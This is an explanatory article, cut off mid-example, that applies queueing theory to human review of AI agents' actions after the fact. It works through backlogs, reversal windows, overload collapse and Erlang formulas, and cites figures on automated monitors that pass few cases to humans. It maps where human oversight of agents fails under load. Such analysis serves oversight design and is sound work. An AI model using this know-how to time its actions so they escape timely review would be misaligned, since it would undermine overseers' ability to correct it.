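# Queueing models of human review backlogs against reversal deadlines

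## Reviewing actions after they have happened

In after-the-fact review, an automated system acts first, and a person later inspects the action and undoes it if it was wrong. This kind of review has become a practical question with AI agents, which are programs that use language models and software tools to edit files, change database records, book travel and move money without asking anyone at each step. Many of an agent's actions can be reversed only for a limited time. Whether a person reaches a mistaken action in time depends on how many actions come in, how many people review them and which ones they take first. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to calculate the answer.

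If an agent deletes a table from a company's database by mistake, the deletion takes effect at once, and a record of it joins a queue of actions waiting for inspection. When a reviewer becomes free, she opens the record, works out what the agent did and decides whether it was right. If it was wrong and the database still holds the old copy, she restores the table. If the old copy expired while the record was in the queue, she has found the mistake too late to reverse it.

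When people review an agent's actions after they happen, a backlog doesn't delay the work, as it would if the agent had to wait for approval. But it can leave errors undiscovered until it is too late to reverse them.

An organisation can review some actions before they happen and others afterwards. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends sorting agent actions into tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, keeps an operator aware of medium-risk ones, and waits for explicit approval of anything high-risk or irreversible. Review after the fact fits the tiers in which the agent does not wait. AWS also warns that an approval process without timeouts can leave agents stalled indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable, and advises operators to monitor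 the depth of the approval queue. People are likely to notice a stalled agent, but reviews of finished actions can fall a day behind unnoticed because the agent keeps working.

Recovery is less well documented than monitoring. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop watching each step an agent takes, some of the checking moves to after the act, and that a check made after a payment or a delivered message comes too late. They examined 63 public papers, technical documents and governance texts about agents and found clearly visible monitoring traces in 37, but recovery mechanisms in only 2. They picked documents rich in runtime detail, and developers may have undo procedures that they do not publish, so the count is better evidence of what is disclosed than of what the systems can do. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance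 in research when they surveyed 435 works for *Always-On Agents*. Researchers have concentrated on how agents store and retrieve information from earlier sessions, and much less on how to recover from bad entries. In a heading, Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability". A reviewer may therefore have an excellent record of what an agent did but no tested way to reverse it.

### The usable window

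The reversal window is the time after an action during which someone can still undo it. A reviewer cannot use all of it, because the inspection and the undoing both take time. Write T for the reversal window, r for the length of a review and u for the time it takes to carry out the undo. If the review starts t hours after the action, the undo is complete at t + r + u, and it succeeds only if

t + r + u ≤ T.

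Moving r and u to the other side gives the latest moment at which a review can usefully start:

D = T − r − u.

D is the usable window, so any delay between the action and its appearance in the queue shortens it. Reviews vary in length, so a cautious planner would use the duration of a slow review in the formula rather than the average.

Published reversal windows run from seconds to months. Snowflake, a cloud database company, keeps earlier versions of changed or deleted data for 24 hours by default, according to its *Understanding & using Time Travel*. Customers on its higher editions can extend this to 90 days for permanent tables, and an administrator can cut it to zero. A 12-minute review leaves 23 hours and 48 minutes of a 24-hour window, minus the time the restore takes.

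US bank transfers over the ACH network, which carries payroll and bill payments, allow more time for reversal. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, requires in *Reversals and Enforcement* that a reversal reach the receiving bank within five banking days of settlement and correct an error on a fixed list, such as a duplicate payment, a wrong recipient or a wrong amount. The rules therefore do not allow a reversal when an agent pays the right supplier the right amount for unwanted goods.

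The window is far shorter for consumer remittances, money that people in the United States send abroad. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, lets a sender cancel up to 30 minutes after paying (*§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers*). If a review takes 12 minutes, at most 18 minutes remain for the provider to receive the cancellation request.

Gmail holds a sent message for five seconds by default and 30 seconds at most, according to *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (Levine, 2023). A 12-minute review therefore leaves no usable window for stopping an email, and hiring more reviewers would not create one. Some payments don't allow even a few seconds for reversal. On the RTP network for instant payments in the United States, the sender cannot cancel, reverse or recall a payment once the receiving side has accepted it, according to the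 network's operator, The Clearing House (2023).

A reversal can fail even when the review starts within a generous window. The right to cancel a remittance ends early if the recipient collects the money or the funds reach the recipient's account, and the reviewer may not know in advance when that will happen. For ACH transfers, the receiving bank has no obligation to process a reversal and may return it because the account lacks the funds, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). D is therefore best read as an upper limit on how late a review can start and still lead to a reversal.

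### Which actions a person can undo at all

Disclosure has no reversal window. Someone can delete a public message, but the people who read it still know what it said. In *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated 17 November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi account for this in a scale of five reversibility classes for the tools that agents use. They applied the scale to 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software.

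| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since no outside state changes | Act alone | 333 |
| R1, restorable | A record of the prior state, authority to write it back, and no outside observer | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step to an acceptable equivalent, at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
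| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists; includes disclosure | Never act alone | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that have an effect, 115 (57%) are irreversible, and only 49 (24%) fall in R1 or R2, where an undo is reasonably straightforward. The other 39 are in R3, where recovery needs a human, and some of these would suit a review queue because the reviewer can fill that role. On these labels, review after the fact could reverse the effects of fewer than half of the 203 tools. The share of actions it could reverse may be quite different, because an agent may call a file editor hundreds of times for every email it sends.

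The labels are drafts written with help from AI systems. The only human check came from Sufi, a coauthor, who mostly approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Of the 148 tools he rated, 75 kept their registry class, 67 moved to a higher (less reversible) one and 6 moved to a lower one. The restorable class kept the smallest share of its tools. All 31 were in the sample, and only one stayed in the class. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat this as an independent test, but most of the changes were toward less reversible classes, which suggests some caution about claims that an agent's actions are easy to undo.

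Their recovery experiments showed that undoing an agent's action can also destroy later work. In one, an agent edited a text file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased both edits in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the versions kept the later work, but where both edits touched the same line it made no change and left the decision to a person. Dropping a database table that the agent had created by mistake also destroyed a row that someone had since added. These small, constructed tests do not show how often the problem arises. But the longer a mistaken action waits for review, the more time people have to build on it, so an undo at hour 23 may well do more damage than one at hour 1, a difference that a model with a single deadline leaves out.

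### The running example and its terms

The running example is a team of 10 reviewers who work around the clock and average 12 minutes per review. Each can complete 5 reviews an hour, so the team can complete 50. The table lists the standard terms, with their values when 40 actions arrive per hour.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate, λ | Actions entering the review queue per hour | 40 |
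| Number of reviewers, s | People reviewing at any moment | 10 |
| Review rate, μ | Reviews that one reviewer can complete per hour | 5 |
| Capacity, C = sμ | Reviews that the whole team can complete per hour | 50 |
| Load, ρ = λ/C | Arrivals as a fraction of capacity | 0.8 |
| Spare capacity, C − λ | Reviews per hour left over after the average arrivals | 10 |
| Backlog | Actions waiting for review | Varies from hour to hour |
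| Usable window, D | Time within which a review must start | 24 hours or 30 minutes |
| Share inspected in time | Fraction of actions whose review starts within D | To be calculated |

A queue with a load above 1 is overloaded. At 60 arrivals an hour, the load would be 1.2, and the backlog would grow without limit if review were the only way actions left it.

All these inputs are assumed and describe no particular company. "Around the clock" means that 10 people are working at any hour, which comes to 1,680 hours a week, or 42 people on 40-hour contracts, not counting leave. Every action enters the queue, and all have the same usable window. Any reviewer can handle any action, one at a time, and reviewers work at the same pace as the queue grows. Assuming a constant pace simplifies the arithmetic, but real reviewers probably don't work that way.

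The two values of D are usable windows, which already exclude the time for review and undo. They correspond to reversal windows of 24 hours 12 minutes and 42 minutes, plus the undo time in each case. Snowflake's default is therefore close to the long case, while the remittance rule, which leaves at most 18 minutes, is stricter than the short one.

### Little's law and the notation for queues

The backlog and the waiting time are two views of the same thing. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects them:

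average backlog = arrival rate × average wait.

The result follows from counting the same hours in two ways. Over a long stretch of H hours, λH actions arrive. If each waits w hours on average, together they spend λHw hours in the queue. Dividing by H gives λw, the average number waiting at any moment. This holds regardless of the order of review or how irregularly the actions arrive, but only if the long-run averages are stable, so it doesn't apply to a backlog that is still growing.

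Suppose the team in the example finds, over several weeks, an average of 16 actions waiting. With 40 arrivals an hour, the average wait is 16/40 of an hour, or 24 minutes. A backlog is easy to count, and a manager can use it to calculate the average wait without timing individual cases.

The average wait does not determine how many actions miss a deadline, though. If every action waits 24 minutes, all reviews start within a 30-minute window. If half the actions wait 48 minutes and the rest do not wait, the average is the same, but half miss the window. Calculating the share reviewed in time requires the full distribution of waiting times, and finding that requires more assumptions about arrivals and reviews.

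Queueing theorists record those assumptions in a shorthand that David Kendall introduced in 1953. In M/M/s, the first letter describes the arrivals, the second describes the length of each service (here, a review), and s is the number of servers (here, reviewers). M stands for "memoryless". Memoryless arrivals occur randomly and independently, so the chance of a new action in the next minute is the same whether the last one came a second or an hour ago. This approximation is reasonable when many unrelated users give agents tasks, but poor when a single fault triggers hundreds of actions together.

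A review is memoryless if the time already spent on it doesn't help predict the time remaining. With an average of 12 minutes, about 15% of such reviews would finish within 2 minutes and about 8% would last more than half an hour. Real review times may vary less. In place of M for memoryless, G allows any distribution of review times, and D (unrelated to the usable window) means that all reviews take the same time. With memoryless arrivals and reviews, the team in the example is an M/M/10 queue.

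### Three measures of success

A team that reviews every action can still fail to reverse most of the errors. A claim that "humans review all agent actions" might refer to any of three quantities, which can differ from one another.

The first measure is the share of actions ever inspected. A team can bring it to 100% by working through the whole queue, however old the cases are. The second is the share inspected in time, which counts only reviews that start within the usable window. This is the share that queueing models predict. The third is the share of errors caught and undone, which is presumably what the organisation cares about most. It also depends on whether the reviewer recognises the error and whether the undo works.

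Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers eventually inspect all 1,000, but start only 800 of the reviews in time. If the errors are spread evenly, 40 of them are among those 800. If reviewers recognise three-quarters of the errors they see, they catch 30, and if nine in ten undo attempts succeed, 27 are reversed. The share of actions ever inspected is then 100%, the share inspected in time is 80%, and the share of errors caught and undone is 54%. The last figure is the share of errors inspected in time multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate and the success rate of the undo: 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.54.

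That result depends on errors being evenly spread. If reviewers could tell which actions were likely to be wrong and took those first, they might reach all 50 errors among the 800, and the third measure would rise to 67.5% while the second stayed at 80%. If the likely errors are instead in the actions with the shortest windows, reviewers can inspect a respectable share of all actions in time and still reach hardly any of the mistakes before they become permanent.

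## When actions arrive faster than reviewers can clear them

The 10 reviewers in the running example can clear 50 actions an hour. If 55 arrive per hour instead of 40, the backlog grows by 5 an hour for as long as the load stays at 55/50, or 1.1. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out when the team will start missing deadlines and how many it will miss.

### The backlog from hour to hour

Write B(t) for the backlog at the start of hour t and A(t) for the number of actions that arrive during that hour. The backlog an hour later is

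B(t+1) = max(0, B(t) + A(t) − C).

The new arrivals join the actions already waiting, and the team removes up to C actions from the total. The formula takes the maximum with zero because reviewers who run out of work cannot start on actions the agent has not yet taken. Five hours of irregular arrivals, averaging 55 per hour, show the effect.

| Hour | Backlog at start | Arrivals | Reviews completed | Backlog at end |
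|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 75 | 50 | 45 |

The 275 arrivals exceed the team's capacity of 250 by only 25, but the backlog ends at 45. The other 20 are reviews the team had time to do in the quiet first hour, before enough actions had arrived.

Taking the maximum with zero can only raise the backlog, so B(t+1) is at least B(t) + A(t) − C. Adding this up over t hours gives

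B(t) ≥ B(0) + (total arrivals in t hours) − Ct.

Over a long period t, total arrivals are close to λt, so the backlog is at least about (λ − C)t. If λ is greater than C, the backlog grows without limit. This holds regardless of how irregular the arrivals are or which actions the reviewers take first, as long as actions leave the queue only when someone reviews them.

At a load of exactly 1, the team would keep up if exactly 50 actions arrived every hour. With random arrivals, it would lose capacity in each quiet spell and never recover it, so the backlog would grow without limit, though much more slowly than at a load above 1. The stability condition for irregular arrivals is therefore λ < C.

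Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) use the same recursion in an appendix to *AI Space Physics*, a paper on governing AI agents, to describe what happens when agents' powers grow faster than people can review them. In their version, arrivals depend on the number of high-risk actions and on any growth in what the agents are able to do, so an agent that installs a payment tool adds to the review queue before it pays anyone. They correctly give average arrivals no greater than capacity as a necessary condition for stability, but the case where the two are equal shows that it isn't sufficient. They offer the model as an engineering approximation and leave each organisation to estimate its coefficients from incidents and measured review delays.

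*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) applies the stability condition to a classifier that passes uncertain cases to human experts. The arrival rate at the human queue is the total request rate multiplied by the share of requests the classifier passes on. An organisation can therefore overload its experts by setting the classifier to pass on more cases, even if the number of requests doesn't rise.

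Longer reviews have the same effect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have severe consequences, writes the recursion in hours of review time instead of numbers of items. At 45 actions an hour and 12 minutes per review, the load on the team of 10 is 0.9. If the agent's work became more complicated and the average review took 13 minutes and 20 seconds, the load would reach 1 even if actions arrived no faster.

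Corrections can use up capacity too. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models workflows that combine manual and AI-assisted tasks, counts all the human attention a task requires, including rework when the AI's output fails. Suppose one action in 20 is wrong and reviewers spend 20 minutes undoing each error. The average time per action rises by a minute to 13 minutes, and capacity falls from 50 actions an hour to about 46. The running example leaves out correction time, so in practice the team might become overloaded somewhat below 50 arrivals an hour.

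### The wait in arrival order

To find out when deadlines start to slip, it helps to ignore the irregularities and treat arrivals and reviews as smooth flows, like water running into a tank faster than it drains. Queueing theorists call this a fluid model. If the queue starts empty, the backlog after t hours is (λ − C)t. A team that reviews in arrival order has to clear all of it before reaching an action that arrives at that moment. At C reviews an hour, the wait is

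W(t) = (λ − C)t / C = (ρ − 1)t.

With 55 arrivals an hour, ρ − 1 is 0.1, so each hour of overload adds 6 minutes to the wait of the next arrival. After 5 hours the backlog is 25 actions and the wait is 30 minutes. After 240 hours, or 10 days, the backlog is 1,200 and the wait is 24 hours. In general, new arrivals begin to miss their deadlines at

t = D / (ρ − 1),

which can be called the time to collapse.

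If expired actions stay in the queue, reviewers still complete 50 reviews an hour and eventually review every action, but they reach those that arrive after day 10 too late to meet the reversal deadline. An action that arrives on day 100, for example, waits 10 days. By day 100 the team has received 132,000 actions and reviewed only the 13,200 from the first 10 days in time, or 10%. That share continues to fall toward zero.

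The delay can also hide the problem from a manager. An action that arrives at hour 240 reaches a reviewer at hour 264, so a manager who tracks how long each case waited before review would first see a missed 24-hour deadline on day 11. By then another 1,320 actions have arrived, and all of them will miss their deadlines too. The manager could see the problem a day earlier by dividing the current backlog by capacity, which gives the wait a new arrival faces.

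*Flow-by-Flow* uses Little's law to conclude that an unbounded backlog means unbounded delay. The law doesn't cover a growing queue, but if a team reviews actions in arrival order, counting the actions ahead gives the same result. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance rules into agent systems, models the cases that agents escalate to human operators as a queue, which is unstable at a load of 1 or more. It treats an escalation as too slow to be useful if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action.

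The smooth-flow figures approximate a random queue. Zhang (2018), in *Fluid Models of Many-server Queues with Abandonment*, proves that the approximation is close for large teams. He models call centres, where callers hang up if they wait too long, much as expired actions leave a review queue when a team discards them. He notes that the approximation works well in overload and underload, but is less accurate when the load is within about 5% of 1. A load of 1.1 is outside that range, but 10 reviewers are not a large team by the standards of this theory.

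The length of the window matters at least as much. If arrivals and reviews are both memoryless, the backlog after 10 days has a standard deviation of about 159 around the smooth-flow value of 1,200, so chance might shift the point when reviews start missing the 24-hour window by a day or two in either direction. After 5 hours, the standard deviation is about 23, nearly as large as the expected backlog of 25. Five hours is therefore only a rough guide to when reviews start missing a 30-minute window, and some actions would miss it well before then.

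### The most that any order of review can achieve

Reviewing actions in the order they arrive does badly here, and a different order could do much better. But over the long run, reviewers can't inspect more than a fraction C/λ of the actions before their reversal deadlines, whichever ones they choose.

The proof counts reviews. Over H hours, λH actions arrive. To be in time, a review of any of them must start between the beginning of the period and D hours after its end, since even the last arrival expires by then. In those H + D hours the team can start about C(H + D) reviews, give or take the 10 that may be in progress at either end. The share inspected in time is therefore at most

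C(H + D) / (λH) = (C/λ)(1 + D/H).

As H grows, D/H shrinks toward zero and the limit approaches C/λ. For the team facing 55 actions an hour, that is 50/55, or 91%, so at least 1 action in 11 must expire unreviewed, however the team arranges its work.

This holds only if the average length of a review stays the same. If reviewers could recognise quick cases in advance, they could skip the slow ones and complete more than 50 cases an hour. More cases would then be reviewed in time, but those left to expire would be the complicated ones, where mistakes may well be most likely.

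By the same formula, a longer window raises the limit, but the gain shrinks over time. Over 30 days, the limit is 93.9% for a 24-hour window and 91.0% for a 30-minute window. Over a year, the limit for the 24-hour window falls to 91.2%, because the team can build up the larger backlog that the window allows only once. While H is shorter than D/(ρ − 1), the formula gives 100% or more and imposes no limit. Reviewing in arrival order collapses at exactly that time, so with a 24-hour window even this simplest order loses nothing for the first 10 days.

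Doubling the usable window to 48 hours would postpone the collapse from day 10 to day 20, and a week would postpone it to day 70. Paying for Snowflake's longest retention period, 90 days, would postpone it to about day 900, if the overload lasted that long. The ceiling remains 91% in every case. Higher loads shorten the postponement and lower the ceiling, as the table shows for the same 10 reviewers.

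| Arrivals per hour | Load | Time to collapse, 24-hour window | Time to collapse, 30-minute window | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.1 | 10 days | 5 hours | 91% |
| 60 | 1.2 | 5 days | 2.5 hours | 83% |
| 75 | 1.5 | 2 days | 1 hour | 67% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 day | 30 minutes | 50% |

A team that reviews in arrival order and never discards expired actions ends up at 0% in every row. Reviewing in a better order and discarding expired actions could raise that figure as far as the ceiling. To raise the ceiling itself, an organisation has to add capacity or reduce arrivals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would require the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers when the review load exceeds a set limit.

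### An overload that ends

Most overloads are presumably temporary. Suppose 55 actions an hour arrive for 20 days, then the rate drops to 45 and stays there. The team reviews actions in the order they arrive and keeps expired ones in the queue.

By the end of day 20, the backlog is 2,400 actions and a new arrival waits 48 hours, the longest wait of the episode. From then on, the team clears 5 more actions an hour than it receives, so emptying the queue takes another 20 days. The wait doesn't drop below 24 hours until day 30.

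All the actions that arrive between day 10 and day 30 miss the 24-hour window. Of these, 13,200 arrive during the second half of the overload (240 hours at 55 an hour) and 10,800 arrive after it has ended (240 hours at 45 an hour). This means 45% of the 24,000 actions arrive when the load is 0.9 and a manager looking only at current arrivals would conclude that the team was coping.

Over the 40 days, 48,000 actions arrive and the team completes 48,000 reviews. Average arrivals equal capacity, but half the reviews start too late. Every review from day 11 to day 31 is late, and these reviews take 4,800 hours of the reviewers' time. With a 30-minute window, about 47,500 of the 48,000 actions would miss the deadline, because the wait would exceed half an hour except in the first and last 5 hours.

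Most of this loss was avoidable. During the 20 days of overload, 26,400 actions arrive, and the team can start at most 25,200 reviews before the last of them expires 24 hours later. At least 1,200 actions must therefore miss their deadline, whatever the order of review. Reviewing in arrival order misses 20 times as many, because the reviewers spend those 20 days on actions that are already irreversible.

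The number of hours needed to clear the backlog left by the overload is the size of that backlog divided by the spare capacity, C − λ. The table shows how recovery from the same 20-day overload varies with the arrival rate afterwards.

| Arrivals per hour after day 20 | Spare capacity per hour | Days to clear the backlog | Misses after day 20 | Total misses, 24-hour window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
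| 40 | 10 | 10 | 4,800 | 18,000 |
| 45 | 5 | 20 | 10,800 | 24,000 |
| 48 | 2 | 50 | 28,800 | 42,000 |
| 49 | 1 | 100 | 58,800 | 72,000 |

The last two rows are less reliable, since loads of 0.96 and 0.98 fall within the range where Zhang warns against smooth-flow estimates. Still, a team that normally runs close to capacity can spend months clearing the backlog from an overload of less than three weeks. Most of the missed deadlines then fall after the overload has ended, when the team can again review actions faster than they arrive.

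A result in *Flow-by-Flow* can be used to calculate how much overload a team can absorb. If admitted work never exceeds capacity by more than a fixed amount over any run of consecutive periods, the backlog never exceeds its starting level plus that amount. When the team reviews actions in arrival order, a review starts in time if the backlog ahead of it is no more than capacity multiplied by the reversal window (C × D). Starting from an empty queue, the team of 10 can therefore tolerate an accumulated excess of 1,200 actions with a 24-hour window, but only 25 with a 30-minute window. A mild overload of 5 actions an hour reaches the 25-action limit in 5 hours, and a single batch could reach it at once.

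### Growing volume and a fixed team

If the number of actions per hour keeps growing and the team doesn't, the maximum share it can inspect in time falls in inverse proportion. Ten reviewers can inspect at most 50% of actions in time when 100 arrive each hour, 25% when 200 arrive, and 12.5% when 400 arrive. *Flow-by-Flow* likewise states that when demand grows at a constant percentage rate, a team with fixed capacity can keep its backlog bounded only by admitting a share of the work that shrinks toward zero.

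Suppose that the team starts at 40 actions an hour and that the volume doubles every six months. Arrivals pass 50 an hour in just under two months. They reach 160 after one year, when the ceiling is 31%, and 640 after two years, when it is below 8%. Doubling the team to 20 would postpone each of these points by six months. To keep the load at 1 after two years, the organisation would need 128 people reviewing at any moment. Steady hiring can't easily keep up with compounding volume unless reviews also become faster or fewer actions need them.

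Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some evidence of this pressure on its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and they describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half the work week to read everything their Claude agents produced. If reading speed stayed the same, they would need the whole week once output doubled, and could read only half the output if it doubled again. They have work besides review, so they would presumably stop reading everything long before that. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees were already building tools to monitor their agents instead.

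The numbers are more extreme for Anthropic as a whole. The company released figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Soni's Reuters report on the release, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents at a time were handling research and engineering tasks on the company's main internal platform in August.

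If each agent takes one action an hour that deserves a person's review, 30,000 actions arrive each hour and the load on the team of 10 is 600. The team can review at most 50 of those 30,000 actions, or one in 600. If it reviews them in the order they arrive, new actions would start to miss a 24-hour window after about 2.4 minutes and a 30-minute window after 3 seconds. To bring the load down to 1, the company would need 6,000 people reviewing at all times, or 25,200 people on 40-hour contracts, again not counting leave.

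The assumed rate of one reviewable action per agent per hour is probably not too high. Soni also reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, all screened automatically before they took effect. If the same 30,000 agents made them all, each made about 45 an hour. Many of these were likely trivial steps that nobody would want to review or undo, and at the assumed rate a person would look at about one in 45.

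Anthropic sends far fewer cases than this to human reviewers. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second automated system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to humans. The team in the running example could complete 8,400 reviews a week. If it had to read all the flagged transcripts, at an assumed 12 minutes each, its load would be about 12 and its ceiling 8.4%. With 50 cases a week, it would be almost idle, even if each took several hours. The human queue is then stable, but people see only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and the automated systems select which ones.

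## Missed deadlines when capacity is sufficient on average

At 45 actions an hour, the load on the team of 10 is 0.9, so the smooth-flow arithmetic used for overloads predicts no backlog. That would be right if an action arrived every 80 seconds and every review took exactly 12 minutes, because nine reviewers would always be busy and one would always be free to take the next action.

Arrivals bunch together and thin out by chance. If they are memoryless and average 45 an hour, the number in any one hour has a standard deviation of about 6.7, and about one hour in five brings more than the 50 actions the team can review. Quiet hours are common too, but the team can't save the unused review time for later. Review times also vary, so several long reviews can coincide and delay the queue even when arrivals are normal. Mathijsen (2017), in *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems*,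 calls this kind of variability "a predominant cause of delay".

### The chance of having to wait

The Erlang C formula gives the probability that all the reviewers are busy when a new action arrives. It applies to any M/M/s queue with a load below 1. Agner Krarup Erlang derived it in 1917 to work out how often telephone callers would have to wait for a free operator.

To derive it, count the actions that are either waiting or under review, and let p(n) be the share of time when there are n of them. Over a long period, the count rises from n − 1 to n as often as it falls from n to n − 1, because it cannot make the same step up twice without coming down in between. Steps up happen at the arrival rate λ. Steps down happen at nμ while some reviewers are free, and at C = sμ once all are busy. Therefore

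λ p(n − 1) = nμ p(n) if n ≤ s,

λ p(n − 1) = C p(n) if n > s.

Write a = λ/μ for the average number of busy reviewers, which is 9 at 45 arrivals an hour. Applying the first equation repeatedly gives p(n) = p(0) aⁿ/n! up to n = s. Beyond that point, each extra action multiplies the share by ρ, so the shares from n = s upward add up to p(s)/(1 − ρ). All the shares together must add up to 1, which fixes p(0) and gives

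P(must wait) = X / (X + 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)!), where X = (aˢ/s!)/(1 − ρ).

This is the share of time when all the reviewers are busy. It is also the share of actions that must wait, because memoryless arrivals are equally likely at any moment, whether or not the reviewers are busy.

For the team of 10 at 45 arrivals an hour, X is about 9,609 and the other terms add up to about 4,760. The probability of having to wait is 9,609/14,369, or 67%. It is this high even though the team is idle 10% of the time, because the idle time is unevenly spread. All 10 reviewers are busy two-thirds of the time, and an average of three are free the rest of the time.

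The factorials become unwieldy for large teams. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give a convenient alternative that starts from B, the probability that a call is lost in a system with no waiting room:

P(must wait) = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/B).

A spreadsheet can find B by starting with B = 1 for no reviewers and adding reviewers one at a time. Adding the nth reviewer changes B to aB/(n + aB). With a = 9, ten steps give B = 0.168, and the formula again gives 67%.

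### From waiting to missing a deadline

When an action must wait, its chance of reaching a reviewer in time depends on how many others are ahead of it. Each extra action in the queue multiplies the probability of that queue length by ρ, so an arrival that must wait finds exactly j others waiting with probability (1 − ρ)ρʲ. If reviewers take actions in arrival order, j + 1 reviews must finish before its own can start.

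This pattern has a useful consequence. Each time a reviewer becomes free, the chance that the action's turn has come is 1 − ρ, however long it has already waited. With all 10 reviewers busy, one becomes free 50 times an hour on average. At a load of 0.9, turns therefore come at a rate of 50 × 0.1 = 5 an hour, which is the spare capacity, C − λ. An event that occurs at a constant rate of 5 an hour fails to occur within D hours with probability e^(−5D). In general,

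P(wait longer than D) = P(must wait) × e^(−(C − λ)D).

Yang and Liu (2026) use the same formula in *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* to calculate how often a language model starts answering within a time limit when requests queue for graphics processors. In a review queue, the formula gives the share of actions whose usable window closes before review starts, if expired actions stay in the queue. The table applies it to the team of 10.

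| Arrivals per hour | Must wait | Average wait | Late, 30-minute window | Late, 24-hour window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 2.5 minutes | 0.3% | Practically none |
| 45 | 67% | 8 minutes | 5.5% | Practically none |
| 48 | 86% | 26 minutes | 32% | Practically none |
| 49 | 93% | 56 minutes | 56% | Practically none |

With a 30-minute window, the team misses about 59 deadlines a day at 45 arrivals an hour and about 660 at 49, an elevenfold increase from a 9% rise in arrivals. All four loads are still below 1, and the team eventually reviews every action.

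The average wait is the probability of having to wait divided by the spare capacity, C − λ. *Erlang Redux*, a 2020 paper on the M/M/m queue, illustrates this by comparing the team with a single reviewer who works as fast as the whole team. With that reviewer, an action would spend 1/(C − λ) hours in the system on average, including its review. The average wait with the real team is that time multiplied by the probability of having to wait. At 45 arrivals an hour, it is 67% of 12 minutes, or 8 minutes.

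Managers can also use the average wait to check whether the model fits their team. By Little's law, an average wait of 2.5 minutes at 40 arrivals an hour implies an average backlog of 1.6 actions. If a team regularly has 16 actions waiting at that arrival rate, its backlog is ten times what the model predicts, and independent random variation does not explain the difference. Possible causes include bursts of arrivals, slower reviews and absent reviewers.

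### Spare reviews per window

The exponent (C − λ)D is the number of reviews the team could complete during one usable window beyond those needed for the average arrivals. With 45 arrivals an hour, the team has 2.5 spare reviews per 30-minute window and 120 per 24-hour window. With 49 arrivals an hour, those figures fall to 0.5 and 24.

The team uses spare reviews to clear backlogs that build up by chance. With 24 spare reviews per window, about 1 in 28 billion actions is late at 49 actions an hour. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, since a power cut or a faulty agent is far more likely to cause a missed deadline, but it shows that independent random variation is not a serious threat to a 24-hour window, even at a load of 0.98. With only one spare review per window, a chance backlog of a few actions can last past the deadline, and about a third of actions are late.

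Since the probability of having to wait can't exceed 1, the late share is at most e^(−k) when there are k spare reviews per window. Whatever the size of the team, three spare reviews keep the late share below 5%, and 4.6 keep it to about 1% or less. For 99% of reviews to start in time, the team of 10 would need a usable window of about 22 minutes at 40 arrivals an hour, 50 minutes at 45, and four and a half hours at 49. The US remittance rule leaves at most 18 minutes, which is too short to meet that target at any of the three rates. At 45 arrivals an hour, about 15% of cancellations would come too late.

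The late share depends on how the team organizes its work as well as on load. Suppose each of the 10 reviewers has a separate inbox that receives 4.5 actions an hour. The load is still 0.9, but the late share rises from 5.5% to 70%, and the average wait from 8 minutes to 1 hour 48 minutes. Each reviewer has spare capacity for only half a review an hour, or a quarter of a review per 30-minute window, and can sit idle while actions wait in a colleague's inbox. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues make the same comparison between separate queues and a shared one.

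### How a few long reviews delay everything else

Erlang's formula assumes memoryless review times. For a single reviewer with memoryless arrivals, a formula that Félix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchine found in the early 1930s gives the exact average wait for any distribution of review times.

A new arrival has to wait for two things. The first is the rest of the review in progress, if there is one. There is one with probability ρ, and it has R hours left on average. The second is the review of every action already in the queue. By Little's law there are λW of them, where W is the average wait, and each takes m hours on average, which adds λWm, or ρW. So W = ρR + ρW, and

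W = ρR / (1 − ρ).

The remaining time R depends on how much review times vary. An arrival is more likely to land in the middle of a long review than a short one, because long reviews occupy more of the day. For a review time S, this makes R equal to E[S²]/(2m), where E[S²] is the average of the squared review times. Substituting it gives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula,

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m,

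where c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. It is 0 if every review takes the same time and 1 if review times are memoryless.

The reviewer with her own inbox and a load of 0.9 might spend 4 hours on one review in 100, perhaps because she has to reconstruct a long chain of an agent's actions, and 9.7 minutes on each of the other 99. The average is still 12 minutes.

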